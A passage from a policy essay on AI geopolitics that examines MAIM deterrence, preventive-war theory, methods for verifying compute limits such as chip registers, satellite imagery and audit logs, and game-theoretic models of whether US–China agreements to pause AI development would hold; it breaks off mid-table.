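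| China acts mostly when it expects the US to yield | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |
| China acts mostly when the US is most determined | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% |

Modest changes in the inputs raise the result from about 14 percent to about 40 percent. A government might start to rely on the threat at 90 percent, but each of the three inputs would have to be nearly 97 percent to reach that level.

Delaney describes the claims as largely independent and multiplies the figures, though he also says that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. The figures can be multiplied even if the claims aren't independent, because each figure is supposed to assume that the earlier claims are true. The risk is that someone estimates the last figure without taking that assumption seriously.

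Suppose 60 percent of possible American governments would yield, and China can partly tell which kind it faces. It acts 80 percent of the time against a government that would yield and 30 percent of the time against one that wouldn't. China still acts 60 percent of the time overall, but the United States yields in four out of five of those cases, which raises the result to 34 percent. China could also be more likely to act when the United States is less likely to yield. It might be most alarmed when American AI is closest to a decisive strategic advantage, which is also when Washington would be least willing to stop. If the United States yielded in 30 percent of the cases where China acted, the result would be only 13 percent.

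Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun, which would make Chinese action more likely. But the United States might also be less inclined to yield if it were already at war.

Another problem is that Delaney counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of such a delay is therefore 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent, whether or not the United States gives in. The 25 percent is the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat, which is closer to what MAIM's supporters want.

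The estimate also leaves out the case in which deterrence fully succeeds. If Washington expected sabotage and so never made a bid, China would have no reason to attack, and the second claim would be false even though MAIM had worked. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, but his three numbers cover only what happens after deterrence has failed and sabotage has begun.

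The remaining 75 percent covers three outcomes. On Delaney's figures, there is a 30 percent chance that China never expects disempowerment, a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to act, and a 17 percent chance that it sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. In that last case, the United States might rebuild rather than go to war. But sabotage would still lead to a continuing confrontation between nuclear powers about twice for every three times it makes the United States yield.

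### The risk of preventive war

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, preventive war, for decades. A state fights a preventive war when it sees a rival growing stronger and attacks while it still can. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that preventive war depends on whether the rising state's rivals can foresee the shift in power. They focus on shifts caused by military investment because those account for most large, rapid shifts.

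In their model, peace holds if everyone can see the investment, because the state knows that a large and rapid shift in power would bring a preventive war and so doesn't invest. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* gives the same account. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for something close to this. If a state can invest unseen, it may be tempted to complete the shift before its rival can react. The rival knows this too, and may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

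The theory supports MAIM where AI projects are visible and counts against it where they are hidden. AI only partly fits Debs and Monteiro's category of military investment, because the data centres and models that might bring military dominance, unlike missiles, also serve the civilian economy. A threat of preventive war is therefore likely to work best against activities that a government could give up without sacrificing economic growth.

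Rehman and his colleagues fear that under MAIM each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks are a danger, but attribute it to the race to build superintelligence. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

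*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper that RAND later published in revised form, compares three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this assessment at the low extreme of the debate and the assessment by Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme.

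In their framework, the risk depends on four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the revised version's conclusion that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the leading state's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that persuading leaders of AI's importance may therefore make them more likely to attack. MAIM has the same difficulty, because its threat is believable only if leaders hold roughly these beliefs.

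Burdette and Demelash also find that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than a state trying to prevent one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI may expect to lose less by attacking, while a state without it would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger. MAIM relies mainly on the weaker or slower power to hold back the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, that power is less likely to strike than MAIM's supporters assume, which lowers the risk of war but also weakens deterrence. The United States could face little sabotage on its way to AGI and then be tempted to attack China to keep it from catching up.

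They suggest making preventive attacks more difficult. If AGI depends on very large amounts of compute, they recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no attacker can stop a project by hitting a few critical sites. This is close to Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium but incompatible with the understanding under MAIM that states will not harden their data centres.

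## Would a rival see a breach in time?

Dispersing and hardening data centres would make them harder to attack and probably harder to monitor. MAIM and a comprehensive treaty both depend on monitoring. A threat of sabotage deters only if the rival can notice a dangerous project in time to stop it, and treaty inspectors must likewise discover a breach before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### False alarms and missed warnings

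The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold centred his criticism of MAIM on visibility in his August 2025 AI Frontiers essay. He worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage. He also worries that American spies might miss a powerful new model design until China is too far ahead.

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but Arnold thinks that algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph those. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too short for analysts to follow. A rival watching the United States would have to track at least a dozen developers of frontier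 models, many of them working at more than one site. An agent close enough to measure a rival's progress can also steal its work, so spying gives the rival reason to hide more and to spread false reports that it is behind.

Arnold expects China to detect a breach more easily than the United States would, because many American companies guard their secrets poorly while Chinese developers work closely with a state that has few limits on counterintelligence. China's habit of releasing open-weight models offsets some of this advantage.

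Nuclear tests were easier to detect than advances in AI are likely to be. After the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nothing like those filters is likely to reveal the first superintelligence or when AI begins to improve itself.

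False alarms could outnumber correct ones even with good intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of bidding for dominance in a given year, and that analysts would catch 90 percent of real bids but also report a bid in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 percent, so about two in three alarms are false. A government that responded to each alarm with sabotage would mostly hit harmless projects. Arnold fears that each side would strike early anyway, because it expected the other to.

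Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for the danger that a rival would miss a breach, just as they blame it for the risk of premature attacks. They are right that giving up MAIM would not help Washington see into Chinese laboratories. However, MAIM needs good visibility more than Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium does, because under MAIM a government plans to attack based on its judgement of a rival's progress, which may be wrong. Their argument is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a much weaker answer to the charge that the danger would make MAIM fail.

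### How much time there would be

Barnett and Scher's condition for a stable balance is that detecting a project and then disabling it must take less time than breakout. The dispute is mostly about how long breakout would take. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, fears that fully automated AI research could leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe his worry as a breakout within days to weeks, though his essay gives no figure, and they themselves expect it to take months to years. Arnold cites a still faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days.

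Nobody has observed fully automated research, so these are all forecasts, but even the slower ones leave a rival less time to respond than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suppose that overall progress becomes only ten times faster. If a rival's intelligence agency needed three months to confirm what it was seeing, and its government needed another month to disable the project, the project would have made 40 months of progress at its old pace. A rival could still try several rungs of the escalation ladder if the acceleration lasted two years, but might have to start near the top if it lasted six weeks.

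Abecassis adds that little separates acceptable use from dangerous use. An AI system that writes software for customers may also be able to design its successor, and its owner can switch it from one job to the other without constructing a new building. A rival that watches construction can therefore learn years ahead that a country will be able to automate its research, and still not know when the country starts doing so.

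### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

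The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source project, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

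Electricity records can help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power at night as during the day. But there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It found the buildings that house only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large sites.

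Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This puts a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster, but the limit is too high to be reassuring. A million H100s averaging 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

### Following the chips and checking their work

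New chips are easier to track from the factory than to search for around the world later. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a register built on this supply chain to keep working even if the treaty's compute limit falls. Its weak point is the chips that owners already hold when it starts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

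Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down its location. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method needs better protection against tampering than current chips may have.

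A verifier that knows where a chip is must still find out what it is doing. One way is to audit a log of the chips' work, which the operator keeps, by repeating a sample of that work on computers both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. Even a small gap in the log could be enough for one. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator can't account for 3 percent of that, it could have reached the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. With 100,000 chips, 0.3 percent would be enough.

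A cruder method is to restrict the cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code.

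| Method | What it shows | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Sites above roughly 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | In use, but power records need local cooperation |
| Register of chips | Where new chips go | Older chips that nobody declared, and smuggled ones | Possible now if chipmakers and governments cooperate |
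| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | What the chip is doing | Needs new or modified chips with better security |
| Logs of declared work, partly repeated | Whether a site did the work it claims | Undeclared sites | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Sensors on networks and power supplies | Differences between claimed and actual activity | Undeclared sites | Needs more research, then installation in each data centre |
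| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | How many chips a site has, and what its staff know | Whatever loyal staff conceal | Available at once, where a state allows it |
| AI verifiers | Whether a project keeps the rules | Violations that the AI fails to recognise | Speculative |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining several independent verification methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that a state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress, and they are unsure how much human sources would reveal.

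In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across scattered sites. They think separate devices for monitoring network traffic might take as little as several months to design and install. New features inside the chips would take years, and a suspicious state couldn't check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

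The studies from RAND, Oxford and MIRI broadly agree that verification is possible but mostly not ready yet. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the studies aren't fully independent. Miles Brundage worked on the RAND and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford and MIRI ones. Five years may also be too long for MAIM, which its supporters expect to last only some years.

### Inspection and exposure

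States have seldom agreed to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring. Each state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying without showing its rival how to threaten it, and if it can't do both, no deal is possible. SALT I avoided the problem because satellites could count missile silos without revealing where submarines were at sea.

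Inspectors would give away little by reporting the location of a large data centre, which satellites already show. They could do more harm inside, because someone who has studied the cooling, backup power and network knows how to shut the place down, and someone with access to the computers might copy the model weights. Another difficulty is that states want to restrict military uses of a technology without losing the civilian ones (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). An owner can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. To tell the difference, an inspector may have to look at the code and data, which are what the owner most wants to protect.

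MAIM changes this problem but does not remove it. Its supporters want each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so an inspection that reveals how to disable a data centre partly serves their aim. A government might accept that if its rival were equally exposed. It would be much less willing to accept the theft of its models, or inspections that revealed how its armed forces and spies were using AI.

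Better technology could let a state prove more while revealing less. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a data centre would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of work. The code doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can later use it to prove that the data haven't changed. The operator would bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. A program there would test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

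Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model, whereas a human inspector would remember any secrets they saw. They call the idea speculative, and Arnold objects that such tools may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds. Both governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the verifier. If it reported a breach without explanation, the accused state would have no stated reasons to dispute, and its rival would have no evidence to examine.

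Verification could even work against MAIM. Harack and colleagues call for research into data centres in containers that armed forces could move to undisclosed places while still proving that the computing inside them followed the rules. This might solve Coe and Vaynman's problem for military chips. But a rival that didn't know where the containers were could not sabotage them, so it would have to rely entirely on the proof.

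### Compute limits that weaken each year

The faster training methods improve, the faster a fixed compute limit weakens. If efficiency rises by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that now needs *C* operations will need *C/gᵗ* after *t* years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years if efficiency rises threefold each year, or about 4.6 × 10²³ if it rises sixfold each year.

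Published estimates of *g* cover much of this range. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Scher and colleagues' threefold figure is near the middle of that interval, and sixfold is a little above it. The estimate describes average progress in predicting text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly.

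The table shows how this could affect a search for the site. It assumes a 100-day training run on H100s at 40 percent of top speed.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | A large site with distinctive cooling |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 | A site too small for satellites to identify reliably |
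| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | Chillers like those on a supermarket |
| 5.3 times | 6.7 × 10²³ | 200 | Perhaps two containers |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | Perhaps two containers |

With a threefold gain, the site would shrink after one year to about the smallest size satellites can reliably identify. With a sixfold gain, one of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip groups could almost do the work alone after three years, and slow cables to the outside would no longer prevent it. Newer chips would shrink the site further.

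The legal limits would weaken at the same speed. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and ban those above 10²⁷. A developer that needs 10²⁶ operations for some capability would need a licence today. It would no longer need one after about two years if the operations required fell threefold each year, or after 15 months if they fell sixfold. MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ would stop covering that capability after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one.

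The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to inspect many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would have to enter universities and ordinary companies, and more owners would have secrets to protect.

Falling compute needs are probably less of a problem for MAIM, at least at first. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so a state that wants to outrun its rivals will still want huge data centres, which those rivals can see. But a small hidden project might eventually be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, even if larger projects elsewhere were more capable. A treaty that bans a capability has a harder task from the beginning, because it must stop everyone who can reach the banned level, including those far behind the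 leaders. MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient training for this reason, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such a restriction would slow the fall in compute needs.

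## Would a short agreement enforce itself?

Detecting a breach helps only if someone responds to it. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no court can compel the United States or China. An agreement between them lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A treaty with an inspectorate can make compliance more likely by adding checks and penalties, while a short agreement has to rely mostly on the incentives the two governments already have.

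### Why states can't simply promise

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer a settlement that reflects it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. He found two main reasons. States may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Political scientists call the second reason the commitment problem.

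*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a bargaining model that can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, so both should prefer an even split. But if one state's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.9, its expected value from a war will rise to 0.72, and it will demand at least that much. That would leave its rival with 0.28 or less, so the rival does better by fighting now for an expected 0.4. Both states would do better with a permanent even split than by fighting now, but the rising state has no way to bind itself to accept that split once it is stronger.

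Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind three kinds of conflict: preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that would change the balance of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI could produce all three. For example, a government that surrendered chips to satisfy a rival would be less able to resist the next demand. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

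Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of Hitler's aims and learned that it could not satisfy them. Inspections could calm a government if its rival was harmless, but they could also reveal a threat that convinced it that it had to act soon.

### Treaties that states want to keep

Environmental treaties also lack a world police force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument, from *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that these treaties work when their terms make both joining and complying worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Countries that stay out lose suppliers and customers, and nearly every country joined. Under a similar rule in MIRI's draft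 treaty, countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips. However, a penalty that makes members comply may also deter countries from joining, so the terms have to encourage both.

By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violators. They blamed most breaches on vague wording or weak administrative capacity, and thought consultation and technical help would work better than penalties. If they were right, a short agreement could work without threats.

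Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but dispute the inference that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who discovers that the district's orchestras make few mistakes despite a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. High compliance may therefore only show that most treaties require little.

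Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

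The hotline agreement of 1963 was shallow in this sense, since neither superpower wanted to cut off the other's messages. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of whether a great power would keep a promise to forgo superintelligence. MAIM's understanding against hardening may start out fairly shallow, because burying data centres is expensive anyway. Even with the same terms, it would become deeper as AI became more valuable and states had more to protect.

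The tariff example also depends on the two countries needing to trade again next year. A threat to end cooperation does little to deter a breach that would bring a decisive strategic advantage, so rivals have to stop such a breach before it succeeds.

### A test for compliance

A simple calculation shows how reliably they would have to do so. Let compliance be worth 0 to a state, a breach that succeeds *G*, and a breach that its rivals stop in time *−L*. If they stop it with probability *q*, the breach is worth

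*(1 − q)G − qL*

on average. This is below zero, so that compliance pays, only if

*q > G/(G + L).*

| Gain from a successful breach (*G*) | Loss from a stopped breach (*L*) | Required chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Certainty |
| 100 | 25 | More than 80% |
| 100 | 100 | More than 50% |
| 100 | 300 | More than 25% |

*q* is the chance that a rival both notices the breach and stops it. If a rival notices nine breaches in ten and stops eight in ten of those, *q* is 0.72. That is enough when *L* is 100, but not when *L* is 25.

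Shallow agreements pass the test easily because *G* is close to zero. Deep ones need a high *q* or a large *L*. If sabotage leaves a state no worse off than stopping would, as MAIM's critics at RAND claim, *L* is zero and only certain detection and interruption would deter. Some of the scholars whom Downs and his co-authors criticise thought that a high chance of discovery would deter a breach with or without sanctions. The formula partly supports them, since a higher *q* always makes a breach less attractive, but when *L* is zero even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

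The calculation leaves out false alarms, differences between leaders, and the possibility that a successful breach ends in catastrophe. Its most serious omission is each side's fear that the other is already cheating. Compliance is worth 0 only if the rival complies as well. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *r* that its rival is secretly breaking out and will succeed, which would cost the state *H* if it had held back. Suppose also that its own breach would spare it that loss. Compliance is then worth *−rH*, and the condition becomes

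*q > (G + rH)/(G + L).*

With *G* and *L* both at 100 and *H* at 200, a state that fully trusts its rival complies if *q* is above 50 percent. If it sees a 25 percent chance that the rival is cheating successfully, the threshold rises to 75 percent. At a 50 percent chance, complying leaves it no better off even if detection is certain. Each government's suspicion also increases the other's, because each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

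Three recent models cover what this test omits. They differ on whether fear of an AI catastrophe would help hold an agreement together.

### When catastrophe does not restrain a racer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy a dominant AI system. The first to do so pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *p* the system stays under control and the leader wins a prize *V*, while with probability 1 − *p* both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

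- Leader: *pV − (1 − p)D − I*
- Follower: *−(1 − p)D*

A state deploys once leading is better than following. The term for catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it cancels, and the prize at which a state deploys is

*V\* = I/p.*

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. With an investment cost of 10 and an even chance of keeping control, a state deploys for any prize above 20, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or 1,000. If that loss would be 100, deployment has a positive expected value only for a prize above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first.

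A nuclear standoff works differently. Let *p* now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that holds back keeps the status quo, which is worth 0, so the threshold for attacking is

*V\* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.*

Here the threshold depends heavily on *D*, the loss from retaliation. With the same numbers, the threshold is 120 if *D* is 100, and 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. As a secure second strike pushes *p* towards zero, the threshold rises without limit.

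The same formula gives the prize at which deploying AI has a positive expected value. The only difference between the two cases is what happens to a state that waits. It probably stays safe in a nuclear standoff, but in Tan's race its rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, so waiting gives no protection. A shorter version of the argument from the Lowy Institute concludes that deterrence will not save the two powers and that they need to restructure the game.

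Sabotage might do that, although Tan does not model it. The paper shows that a loss borne only by the state that deploys raises the threshold, and sabotage imposes such a loss. Suppose each side would stop half of the other's bids, a state whose bid is stopped loses an extra 80, and nothing further happens after a failed bid. The result depends on what the state expects its rival to do.

| Situation | Prize needed if catastrophe costs 100 | Prize needed if it costs 1,000 |
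|---|---|---|
| AI race without sabotage | 20 | 20 |
| AI race with sabotage, rival expected to bid anyway | 200 | 200 |
| AI race with sabotage, rival expected to hold back | 300 | 1,200 |
| Nuclear first strike | 120 | 1,020 |

In the second row, sabotage makes bidding much less attractive, but the catastrophe still cancels out because half of the rival's bids would get through too. Fear of catastrophe restrains a state again only in the third row, where the state expects that nobody will deploy if it doesn't. Sabotage can therefore restore the nuclear link, but only if each government believes the threat has deterred the other too. MAIM's supporters hope governments will believe this, but tacit signals may not be enough to convince them.

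Tan suggests two other remedies. One is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, and the other is an agreement to share the prize. In the model, an equal split removes all incentive to deploy first. Both remedies face the commitment problem when the developer is a great power. Somebody would have to hold the deposit out of its reach, and a state that had just won dominance would have to honour its promise to share.

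The model also gives reason to doubt that an accident would bring the powers together, as Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI expects. An accident might persuade both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the cost of a catastrophe cancels out in the model. An accident could even speed up the race if each government believed its own systems were safer than its rival's. If a catastrophe costs 100, a state that gives itself a 50 percent chance of keeping control and its rival 45 percent would deploy for a prize above 10, half the original threshold.

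### When a pause is in a state's own interest

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose once between racing for superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that races against one that pauses is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. "Pausing" therefore means developing slowly and carefully, and even if both states pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence.

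A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs everyone *C*. The model also includes the uncertainty *σ* about who will win, which weakens the link between a lead and victory. If the two states are equally capable, a state does better to pause, given that its rival pauses, when

*C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.*

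A higher threshold applies if the rival is racing. The table shows both for the settings that Roussel and colleagues use, assuming equal capability.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Catastrophe needed for a pause if the rival pauses | Catastrophe needed for a pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

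In the first row, both governments race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect from each other. Between those values the problem is trust. Each government will do what it expects the other to do, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. A short agreement could be very useful in this middle range. Even a bare declaration might help both governments expect a mutual pause, which is the better outcome, and neither would then gain by breaking its word.

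The range shifts if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the state behind will not join a pause until *C* is about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

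Catastrophe doesn't cancel out here because a state's own restraint lowers the total risk. If the state pauses and still wins, nobody loses control. The results depend heavily on the assumption that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. If a careful winner still had a 5 percent risk of losing control, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to about 2.7, or to about 6 with a 10 percent risk.

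Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising and may make a pause achievable. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed it. These show that people worry more, but they are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. The states in the model also make one visible choice and can't cheat in secret, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a pause could be unfeasible without verification.

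### When the time to respond runs out

Gan's model centers on secret cheating. A leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities while they continue safety research. Most of the follower's progress had come from learning what the leader had discovered, and it has less left to learn this way as the gap closes. If it starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to find out and resume its own capabilities work.

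At each review date the two governments compare four outcomes. Both pausing is worth 2.5 to each of them and both racing is worth 1. A breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time brings the cheat 3.2 and leaves the rival with 0.6. Compared with complying, a successful breach therefore gains 0.7, while discovery brings back the race and loses 1.5. The simple test gives

*q > 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32.*

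A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, and neither state has to sabotage anything. The threshold is this low because both governments value the pause highly and lose it if they cheat. At that level of monitoring, a breakout attempted anyway would succeed about two times in three. To keep the chance of success below 10 percent, a government would need about six times as much monitoring. At Gan's prices this would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that each side gains from the pause.

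Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that begins to cheat later can catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if it began cheating at the start, 8.6 months after a year and only 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors could therefore take 31 months on average to expose a breach at the start, but no more than 15 months after two years. Neither country gains enough from the pause to justify monitoring that exposes a breach in less than 18 months on average. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

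| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement still pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower's rival takes two months to respond after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |
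| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Gan stresses that these dates follow from chosen inputs and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. One especially disputable input is that the follower counts as having won once it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first, so the follower would gain nothing by cheating if only that level mattered. Even so, the direction of the result seems fairly robust, because a state that accumulates chips during a pause can do more with them when it cheats.

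### Which assumptions drive the results

| Model | What a state expects if it holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival deploys an equally dangerous system | None on the decision to deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | The total risk falls, because a careful winner keeps control | A pause becomes more attractive |
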